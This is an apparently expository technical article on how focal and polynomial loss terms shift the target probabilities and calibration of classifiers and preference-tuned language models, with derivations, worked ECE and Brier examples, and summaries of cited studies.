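# How focal and polynomial loss terms affect the calibration of preference-tuned models

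## Confidence, calibration and the losses used in preference tuning

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that wins. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. The loss function, which training minimises, links the two. The usual losses in preference tuning are versions of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Focal loss and polynomial loss modify cross-entropy to change how strongly training responds to examples the model is already sure of or has got wrong. Researchers know a fair amount about how these modifications affect the calibration of image classifiers, but much less about their effect on preference-tuned language models, partly because such models have more than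 one kind of confidence.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's final layer outputs a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. With two classes, only the difference $z$ between the scores matters, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

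Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 on the correct class costs 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, while a confident mistake that leaves only 0.01 for the correct class costs 4.6. Suppose now that an input belongs to the first of two classes with true probability $q$, and the model gives that class probability $p$. The expected loss is

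$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and its slope is zero exactly where $p = q$. So honesty is the best policy under cross-entropy, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probability is a proper loss. The probability that minimises the expected loss is the loss's target probability, and for cross-entropy the target is the truth and nothing else.

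A network trained with cross-entropy can still give the wrong probabilities because the training set contains only one label per photograph, not $q$. For each photograph, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. The size of the gradient with respect to the score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is small at a probability of 0.99 but never reaches zero. Once a network with enough capacity gets all its training labels right, it can lower the loss further only by raising the scores.

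Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast confidence grows in the simplest case, a linear classifier on data that a flat boundary can split without error. No finite set of weights minimises the loss in this case. After $t$ training steps, the weights have grown like $\log t$ and the loss has shrunk like $1/t$. For the training examples nearest the boundary, the remaining doubt, $1-p$, falls about tenfold with every tenfold increase in steps, which is slow, but nothing in the loss stops it. The theorem covers linear models and a few restricted deep ones. The argument for deep networks in general is similar but looser. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) calls this growth of the weights "weight magnification" and counts the resulting rise in confidence among the key causes of miscalibration.

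Rising confidence doesn't necessarily worsen calibration, since accuracy on new data may rise too. According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), larger scores widen the gap between confidence and accuracy if a group of predictions is already overconfident and its accuracy stays the same, but they can narrow it if the group is underconfident. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, accuracy did not keep up with confidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. In one training run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the cross-entropy on test images got worse, which means the network picked the right class more often even as its probabilities deteriorated.

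### Measuring the gap

The textbook illustration of calibration is 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out right. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident at that level; if 95 do, it is underconfident. Nobody can check this separately for every possible probability with finite data, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

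$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$.

Suppose a model makes five predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets four right, then makes five with confidence 0.6 and gets two right. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.4 in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins.

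Two other measures can be computed from the same ten predictions. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 (the version for many classes also adds the squared errors on the classes the model didn't pick). Here it is 0.225, and lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.71, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and depends only on the order of the confidences.

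The difference shows when one leaves the ten answers alone and changes only the confidences.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first five, 0.6 on the other five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.4 on the other five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Correcting the two confidence levels brings the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. But a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 also has an ECE of zero, because six of the ten answers are right, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. The Brier score, which is proper, penalises the uniform 0.6 more heavily than the overconfident original.

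A language model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well and still be badly calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3 4B whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The answers were right 53 per cent of the time, and the confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.775 but an ECE of 0.411. Calibration can also improve with little or no change in accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the cross-entropy of Llama-3-8B's confidence from 4.987 to 0.498 while answer quality held steady or rose slightly.

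The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. It is therefore safer to compare ECE values within one study than between studies.

Temperature scaling and label smoothing are two standard remedies against which any change of loss can be compared. Temperature scaling divides a trained model's scores by one number, fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same, but it reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network above from 16.5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Label smoothing acts during training and replaces the target of 1 with a lower value, such as 0.9. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the loss on a single example is lowest at a score difference of about 2.2, whereas with a target of 1 it keeps falling as the difference grows.

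### The losses used in preference tuning

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides language model training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labels are relative, so an annotator who picks one of two poems does not score either one.

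The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such verdicts to scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\bigr).$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that annotators prefer either one is 0.5. If 70 per cent of annotators would choose response A, its reward should be higher by about 0.85. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by its downstream effects, not by its raw score.

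A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. Its training loss is the negative log-probability of the verdicts that annotators gave:

$$L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to earn high reward from this reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model. They started from the objective of the older recipe, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the tuned model $\pi$ and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference tuning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from the reference. This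 objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the tuned model's probability of a response $y$ divided by the reference model's probability of the same response. Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\rho(y)+\log Z(x)\bigr].$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

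$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\bigr).$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being tuned and its probability under the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, both terms are initially zero, so every pair starts with a preference probability of 0.5.

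The reward-model loss and the DPO loss are both ordinary two-class cross-entropy for predicting which of two responses the annotator preferred. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores of the two responses, let $p=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is $-Y\log p-(1-Y)\log(1-p)$. If the annotator chose A, this is $-\log\sigma(s_A-s_B)$. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\log\sigma(s_B-s_A)$, because $1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z)$. In both cases, the loss is the negative log-sigmoid of the score difference, preferred minus rejected. The two losses differ only in how the scores are computed. A reward model gets them from an output layer, and DPO gets them from log-ratios of probabilities.

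As with cross-entropy in classifiers, when a pair of answers has enough varied verdicts, the target is the share of annotators who would choose answer A. But if the pair has only one verdict, its loss keeps falling as the score difference grows in favor of the chosen answer, however divided a larger panel would have been. This matters more for preferences than for simple image labels, because reasonable people disagree about which of two answers is better. Lambert notes that the most common practice is to train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

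The equivalence also means that focal and polynomial terms can be added to the DPO loss. The gradient of that loss weights each pair by $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the observed preference. Pairs in which the rejected response has the higher score therefore count for more than pairs the model confidently ranks correctly. Adding a focal or polynomial term changes these weights.

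### Three quantities that can each be calibrated

Thies, Bengs and colleagues point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) that writers on preference tuning use "calibration" in several senses. Some apply it to a language model's confidence in its answers, others to the probabilities of a reward model. A preference-tuned language model has at least three probabilities that one could check.

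The preference probability, $p$ in the last few paragraphs, is the probability that one response beats another. It is calibrated if, among all pairs that get 0.7, the first response wins 70 per cent of the time. Whether this holds depends on the population of annotators and the distribution of comparisons. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes explicit that a language model judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on another. Calibration also differs from ranking accuracy. Thies and colleagues tested reward models that had to pick the best of four responses and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark accuracy. The correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following.

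The answer probability is the probability a language model assigns to the answer it produces, computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the word fragments in which these models write). This is straightforward for a multiple-choice letter, but for longer answers researchers must choose how to combine the token probabilities, for instance by taking their geometric mean so that length doesn't matter. A related measure, P(True), is the probability of the token "true" when the model is asked whether a given answer is correct.

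Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its reply, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". Because the model generates it as text, it may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) describes using DPO to bring the two together without considering whether the answers are correct. The two could therefore match perfectly and still be equally miscalibrated.

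Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with answer probability on identical answers, using five open models and four question sets. They prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, then kept the answer fixed and measured its token probabilities while varying only the text before it. The mean answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Judged by answer probability, the same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.568 for answer probability after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. A claim that tuning made a model "overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless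 it specifies the measure of confidence and the text that preceded the answer.

A tuned model's answer probability, stated confidence and preference probability can differ in how well calibrated they are. Suppose we ask a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers "1869" with an answer probability of 0.97, adding that it is about 70 per cent sure. Its implicit rewards give this reply a 0.8 probability of being preferred to one that says 1859. We can't judge calibration from one question, so suppose the model produces the same three numbers on 100 questions. It gets 70 right, and annotators prefer its reply to the alternative 80 times, because they sometimes choose a wrong answer that reads well. The stated confidence and the preference probability are then perfectly calibrated, while the answer probability is 27 points too high.

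The DPO loss does not rule this out. Xie and colleagues note that DPO performs maximum-likelihood estimation on preference probabilities, not output probabilities. The loss depends on how far the two responses have moved apart relative to the reference model, so the absolute probability of either can rise or fall. Lambert describes DPO's tendency to lower both, the rejected response's more. Preference and output probabilities also differ greatly in scale. With $\beta = 0.1$, a preference probability of 0.88 requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion, relative to the reference model. This is a small shift per token when spread over 200 tokens, but would be enormous for a one-token answer.

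### The kinds of evidence

A loss term acts directly on the preference probability and affects the other two quantities only through other changes in the network. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of this process. Mathematical analysis gives the exact target probability of each loss and shows which results for classifiers also hold for reward models and DPO. It assumes that the model can reach the target and that there is enough data to define it, so it can't be used to predict where a real training run will stop. Controlled experiments on classifiers can show this because they change only the loss, but they mostly use images whose labels few people would dispute.

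The most relevant experiments change the loss of a reward model or of DPO, but there are few of them. Other studies measure answer probabilities before and after preference tuning, and mostly find that calibration gets worse. These studies show how large the problem is, but because they compare stages of training, they can't by themselves isolate the effect of a particular loss term. Tests under distribution shift measure whether good calibration on familiar data lasts when the questions change. Tests of stated confidence and refusal measure the behaviour that users see, which is the furthest removed from the loss.

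## Mathematical analysis of the probability each loss aims at

Cross-entropy has its minimum at the true probability, so any miscalibration under it comes from limited data or from the way training runs. Focal loss and polynomial loss have their minima elsewhere, so a model that minimised either of them perfectly, with unlimited data, would still produce wrong probabilities. The size and direction of this error follow from a little algebra. Real networks rarely reach these minima, so focal or polynomial loss can still produce better calibration than cross-entropy.

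### The focal and polynomial terms

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection, where easy examples of the commonest class can dominate training. They multiplied cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes surer of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and $\gamma\ge 0$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\gamma=0$ the loss is plain cross-entropy. With $\gamma=2$, the value Lin and colleagues suggested, the factor multiplies the loss by 0.81 for a hard example with $p=0.1$ and by 0.01 for an easy one with $p=0.9$.

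Polynomial loss comes from rewriting cross-entropy as an infinite sum. Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, expanded it in powers of $1-p$, the probability the model still gives to wrong classes:

$$-\log p=(1-p)+\tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac13(1-p)^3+\dots$$

Multiplying by the focal term adds $\gamma$ to every power and leaves the coefficients alone:

$$L_{\text{focal}}=(1-p)^{1+\gamma}+\tfrac12(1-p)^{2+\gamma}+\tfrac13(1-p)^{3+\gamma}+\dots$$

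Leng and colleagues kept the powers where they were and changed the coefficients instead. Changing only the first coefficient gave most of the available gain in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They call the resulting loss Poly-1, and it takes one extra line of code:

$$L_{\text{poly}}=-\log p+\varepsilon(1-p).$$

The first coefficient is now $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is restricted to $-1$ or above so that this coefficient can't be negative. At $\varepsilon=-1$ the first term disappears, and the loss resembles focal loss with $\gamma=1$.

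The first of the infinitely many terms in cross-entropy can have a large effect because it supplies most of the slope when $p$ is high. The full slope with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$, and the first term contributes exactly 1, so its share is $p$, or 90 per cent at $p=0.9$. When Leng and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, the first term supplied more than half of the gradient during the last 65 per cent of the training steps. The high powers matter early in training, when $p$ may be 0.001 and the 500th term still has about 0.6 times the slope of the first. Leng and colleagues found that cutting the series short lowered accuracy unless they kept more than 600 terms.

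### How hard each loss pushes on the score

Training changes the scores, and the probabilities follow. What counts is therefore the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference $z$. Since $p=\sigma(z)$, the slope of $p$ in $z$ is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying this by the slope of the loss in $p$ gives

$$\frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{dz}=-(1-p),$$

$$\frac{dL_{\text{focal}}}{dz}=-(1-p)\bigl[(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p\bigr],$$

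$$\frac{dL_{\text{poly}}}{dz}=-(1-p)(1+\varepsilon p).$$

The minus signs mean that each training step raises the score of the correct class. For all three losses, the size of the slope is $1-p$, its value under cross-entropy, times a multiplier $m(p)$. The multiplier is 1 for cross-entropy, the expression in square brackets for focal loss, and $1+\varepsilon p$ for polynomial loss.

| Push on the score at | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
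|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 1.102 | 0.298 | 0.003 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=-0.5$ | 0.855 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=2$ | 1.080 | 1.000 | 0.280 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$ | 1.620 | 2.500 | 0.820 |

At $p=0.9$, the gradient of the focal loss with respect to the logit is about 1/35 as large as that of cross-entropy, while the gradient of the polynomial loss with $\varepsilon=8$ is 8.2 times as large. This polynomial gradient is largest near $p=0.44$, where the model is undecided, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is largest on examples the model gets badly wrong.

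At $p=0.1$, focal loss has a larger gradient than cross-entropy, because raising $p$ lowers the focal loss through both the logarithm and the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* proves that the ratio of the focal gradient to the cross-entropy gradient starts at 1, rises, and then falls to 0, crossing 1 again at a threshold of $p$ that depends on $\gamma$ (about 0.4 for $\gamma=1$, about 0.25 for $\gamma=3$). Confidence should therefore grow faster than under cross-entropy at first and more slowly later. The last-layer weights of a ResNet-50 followed this pattern. They were larger under focal loss early in training, and the order reversed somewhere between epochs 150 and 250. For $\gamma \geq 7$, the gradient is close to zero by $p=0.5$, so training stalls while the model's predictions are still uncertain.

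Values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 cause a different problem, numerical instability. The gradient contains the factor $(1-p)^{\gamma-1}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, even though the gradient as a whole goes to zero. A computer that multiplies a very large number by a very small one can produce a meaningless result. *A Note on the Stability of the Focal Loss* (van Leeuwen et al., 2025) demonstrates the instability in this range of $\gamma$ and proposes a small modification that removes it.

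### The target probability with two classes

A proper loss is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) lists log loss (cross-entropy) and squared loss as strictly proper, the count of errors as proper but not strictly proper, and absolute loss as not proper. With two classes, absolute loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class, which is the term that polynomial loss adds. If a class has a true probability of 0.7 and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected value of this term is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p=0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. Minimising this term alone would therefore push the model to report certainty instead of 70 per cent.

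The target probability of the full loss is a balance between two pushes. Let $\eta$ be the true probability of the first class (the previous section called it $q$), and let $p$ now be the model's probability for that same class, whichever label turns up. With probability $\eta$ the label is the first class and training pushes the score difference up. With probability $1-\eta$ it is the second class, to which the model gives $1-p$, and training pushes the score difference down. The expected loss is lowest where the two balance:

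$$\eta\,(1-p)\,m(p)=(1-\eta)\,p\,m(1-p).$$

For cross-entropy $m=1$, and the solution is $p=\eta$. For polynomial loss the condition becomes

$$\eta(1-p)(1+\varepsilon p)=(1-\eta)\,p\,\bigl(1+\varepsilon(1-p)\bigr),$$

which simplifies to

$$p=\eta+\varepsilon(2\eta-1)\,p(1-p).$$

The second term on the right is the miscalibration. It is zero when $\eta$ is 0, 0.5 or 1. At other values of $\eta$, a positive $\varepsilon$ moves the target away from 0.5, towards the more likely class, and a negative $\varepsilon$ moves it towards 0.5.

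For $\eta=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=2$, the equation becomes $0.8p^2+0.2p-0.7=0$, whose positive solution is $p=0.819$. At this value, both sides of the balance condition are about 0.335. Focal loss has no comparable closed-form solution, but a numerical search for $\gamma=2$ finds $p=0.578$, where both sides of its balance condition are about 0.131.

| Target probability if the truth is | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
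|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=-0.5$ | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=2$ | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$ | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Starting a model at the true probability shows the direction of these shifts. At $p=\eta=0.7$ under focal loss with $\gamma=2$, the expected upward push is 0.05 and the expected downward push is 0.21. The probability falls because focal loss gives little weight to the 70 per cent of labels that the model rated more likely and almost full weight to the other 30 per cent. Under polynomial loss with $\varepsilon=2$, the upward push is 0.50 and the downward push is 0.34, so the probability rises. Only the ratio of the pushes affects where the probability would settle, so doubling a loss everywhere changes only how fast the model moves.

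These errors are large by the standards of calibration research. If every prediction had a true probability of 0.7, a model that exactly minimized its loss would have an ECE of 12 percentage points with either $\gamma=2$ or $\varepsilon=2$. It would be underconfident with $\gamma=2$ and overconfident with $\varepsilon=2$. In every row of the table, though, the more likely class still gets the higher probability, so the model's choices would be as accurate as under cross-entropy.

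### Recovering the true probability

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved the general versions of these facts for focal loss with any number of classes. It is strictly proper only when $\gamma=0$. At the minimum it keeps the classes in their true order, so the top class is the right one to pick. And a fixed formula turns the target probabilities back into the true ones. If the target gives class $i$ the probability $v_i$, then

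$$\eta_i=\frac{v_i/m(v_i)}{\sum_k v_k/m(v_k)}.$$

For the example above, $v=0.58$ and $0.42$ with $\gamma=2$ give $m=0.442$ and $0.759$. Dividing each $v$ by its $m$ gives 1.313 and 0.553, and the first is 70 per cent of their sum. Unlike temperature scaling, the formula has no parameters to fit. Because of the balance condition, the same calculation works for polynomial loss, with $m(v)=1+\varepsilon v$.

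An improper loss of this sort preserves the information about the true probability, but on a distorted scale. *Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) makes the same point about several commonly used improper losses, which become strictly proper when a suitable link function, a fixed map from outputs to probabilities, is applied to the model's outputs. Some losses have no such map, including the hinge loss of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

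Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with three classes and one input variable, where they knew the true probabilities. Small networks trained with cross-entropy estimated these probabilities well. Networks trained with focal loss at $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=5$ made about as many classification errors but were underconfident, more so at $\gamma=5$. Temperature scaling reduced the gap between estimated and true probabilities, but much of it remained. Applying the formula brought the gap close to zero.

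### Two classes and many

With two classes, the focal target is always underconfident unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) proved in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that the target's score difference is the true score difference divided by a number between $\gamma$ and $\gamma+1$. For example, when $\gamma=2$ and the true probability is 0.7, the focal target is 0.58. The corresponding score differences are 0.85 and 0.32, so the divisor is about 2.7. Aiming at the focal target in this case is much like aiming at the true probability and then applying temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.7.

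Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that the target is always underconfident when its top probability exceeds 0.5, but with many classes the top probability can be low enough to make the target overconfident. The thresholds come from the same multiplier $m$. For $\gamma=2$, the target is overconfident if its top probability is below about 0.10 and underconfident if it is above about 0.30. In between, the result depends on the other classes' probabilities. For example, if one of 1,000 classes has a true probability of 5 per cent and the rest share the remainder equally, focal loss with $\gamma=2$ aims at 5.9 per cent for the leading class. At such low probabilities $m$ is above 1 and still rising, so focal loss raises the leading class's probability more strongly than the others'. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found no overconfidence with fewer than five classes, and with five they found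 it only when $\gamma$ was at or below 0.03.

Shah and colleagues analyzed the whole distribution, not just the highest probability. Focal loss moves probability from the most likely outcomes to the middling ones, and the target approaches a uniform distribution as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. With four or more classes, it can also reduce probabilities that were already tiny, which they call over-suppression. This is a drawback because people often choose focal loss to help rare classes. They proved that over-suppression can't happen with two classes and conjectured the same for three. For any fixed number of classes, a large enough $\gamma$ removes it.

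Polynomial loss is simpler. With any number of classes its target is

$$p_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\lambda-\varepsilon\eta_i},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For positive $\varepsilon$ the ratio $p_i/\eta_i$ rises with $\eta_i$, so the likeliest class always gains and the target is overconfident unless the truth is uniform or certain. For negative $\varepsilon$ it is underconfident with the same exceptions. The number of classes never reverses the direction.

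A choice between two responses is a two-class problem, so the cases that matter most for preference tuning are the simple ones.

### Why a loss with the wrong target can calibrate better

Expected focal loss is minimized by predicting 0.58 when the true probability is 0.70, yet researchers recommend it for calibration. The best explanation is that two errors cancel. A large network trained with cross-entropy overshoots its target probability on new data, and a loss whose target is too low can offset that overshoot.

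Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, made this precise by splitting focal loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{focal}}(v,y)=L^{*}\bigl(C(v),y\bigr).$$

Here $v$ is the model's output, $y$ is the label, $L^{*}$ is a proper loss, and $C$ is a fixed map that raises confidence, identical to the recovery formula above. Training with focal loss is then the same as adding $C$ as a final layer and training the resulting network with a proper loss, and the gradients are identical. But the user reads the probabilities before $C$ is applied, so they are less confident. Komisarenko and Kull give the example of 100 identical inputs, 80 of them positive. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ leads the model to output around 0.62 (more exactly, 0.627), which $C$ would turn back into 0.8.

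With two classes, $C$ is almost indistinguishable from temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. Komisarenko and Kull proved that it multiplies the score difference by a factor between $\gamma+1-\tfrac12\log(\gamma+1)$ and $\gamma+1$, or 2.45 to 3 for $\gamma=2$. Their lower limit is tighter than Shah and colleagues', and their upper limit is the same. The line $0.95\gamma+0.85$ fits this factor closely. The corresponding lines are $0.64\gamma+0.91$ for three classes and $0.47\gamma+0.85$ for four, so a given $\gamma$ has less effect as classes are added. The match also gets worse, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at large $\gamma$.

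Suppose that overfitting inflates the score difference on new data by a factor of 2.6, so that a cross-entropy model gives 0.90 where the truth is 0.70. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ aims at a score difference about 2.7 times too small. If overfitting inflates that difference by the same factor, the focal-loss model gives 0.69. Komisarenko and Kull put the argument in terms of temperatures. Cross-entropy networks typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to correct them, $C$ acts like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 for common values of $\gamma$, and the product of the two temperatures is about 1.

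The weak point of the argument is its assumption that overfitting inflates scores by the same factor whatever the loss. The decomposition doesn't guarantee this, and focal loss changes training in ways that should affect the factor. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect more than its predicted size. On CIFAR-100, the temperature that Komisarenko and Kull had to apply after training fell steadily from 1.45 with cross-entropy to 0.65 with $\gamma=7$, so their networks went from overconfident to underconfident as $\gamma$ rose. But starting from 1.45, a constant inflation factor would imply a much lower temperature at $\gamma=3$ than the 0.91 they found.

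If two errors cancel, the best $\gamma$ should depend on the size of the overshoot. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, who had already suggested cancellation, found this on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in ten classes. The best $\gamma$ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, rising to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on only a tenth of the data. So a $\gamma$ that suits one network and dataset can't be assumed to suit another where the overshoot is smaller.

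### The entropy bound

An older explanation involves entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* offers the inequality

$$L_{\text{focal}}\ge L_{\text{CE}}-\gamma H(p).$$

The right-hand side is cross-entropy with a reward for spread-out predictions, and the paper's interpretation is that focal loss fits the labels while keeping the entropy up. The proof uses Bernoulli's inequality, $(1-p)^\gamma\ge 1-\gamma p$ for $\gamma\ge 1$, to bound the focal term below by cross-entropy minus a correction. The correction contains the entropy terms weighted by the label probabilities. These weights are at most 1, so replacing them with 1 can only lower the right-hand side further.

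Minimizing a loss doesn't necessarily minimize a lower bound on it, and this bound is loose. With two classes, $\gamma=2$ and $p=0.9$ for the correct class, the focal loss is 0.001 and the bound is $-0.54$. The loss can't be negative, so the bound doesn't show where its minimum lies. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also note that the entropy argument gives a reason to expect only underconfidence, so it can't explain the overconfident targets that appear with many classes.

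Shah and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact statement. The focal target has at least as much entropy as the true distribution whenever no outcome falls in the over-suppressed range. This condition holds in every two-class problem. So the intuition was right for most practical cases, although the inequality doesn't prove it.

### The curvature account

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, propose that focal loss improves calibration by reducing curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the network's weights move away from a minimum. They first argue from the entropy bound that focal loss reduces the sharpness of the likelihood, provided that the distributions of the weights before and after training are close. They then expand the loss around the best-fitting weights. The curvature, given by the second-order term, is that of cross-entropy multiplied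 by $(1-p)^\gamma$, so at $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=2$ it is a hundred times smaller. This expansion treats the focal factor as a constant, although it also changes with the weights.

They state the link from curvature to calibration as a conjecture and test it on CIFAR-100. In every architecture, the largest curvature of the loss on validation data fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. The ECE fell and then rose, with its minimum around $\gamma=3$ or 4 for most networks and around 10 for a vision transformer, so calibration was best at moderate curvature. They also trained a small two-layer network with cross-entropy and a direct penalty on curvature, and its ECE fell as the penalty grew.

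The last result is the strongest evidence because it separates curvature from the focal term, but it comes from one small network. Low curvature can't by itself produce good calibration, since multiplying any loss by 0.01 cuts its curvature a hundredfold without moving its minimum. The rest of the evidence has a simpler explanation, because cancelling errors would also make calibration error lowest at moderate $\gamma$.

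### Finite data and optimisation

All of the targets above minimise an expected loss, averaged over infinitely many labels for the same input. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2025) likewise describes the guarantee of proper losses as a property of the minimiser of the full risk, the loss averaged over the entire population. With only one label per photograph, focal loss has its minimum at $p=1$, as a footnote in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* acknowledges, and so does polynomial loss for any $\varepsilon\ge -1$. A network flexible enough to fit every example separately therefore moves towards $p=1$ under all three losses. The value 0.58 applies only where the network must give one answer to many inputs with mixed labels.

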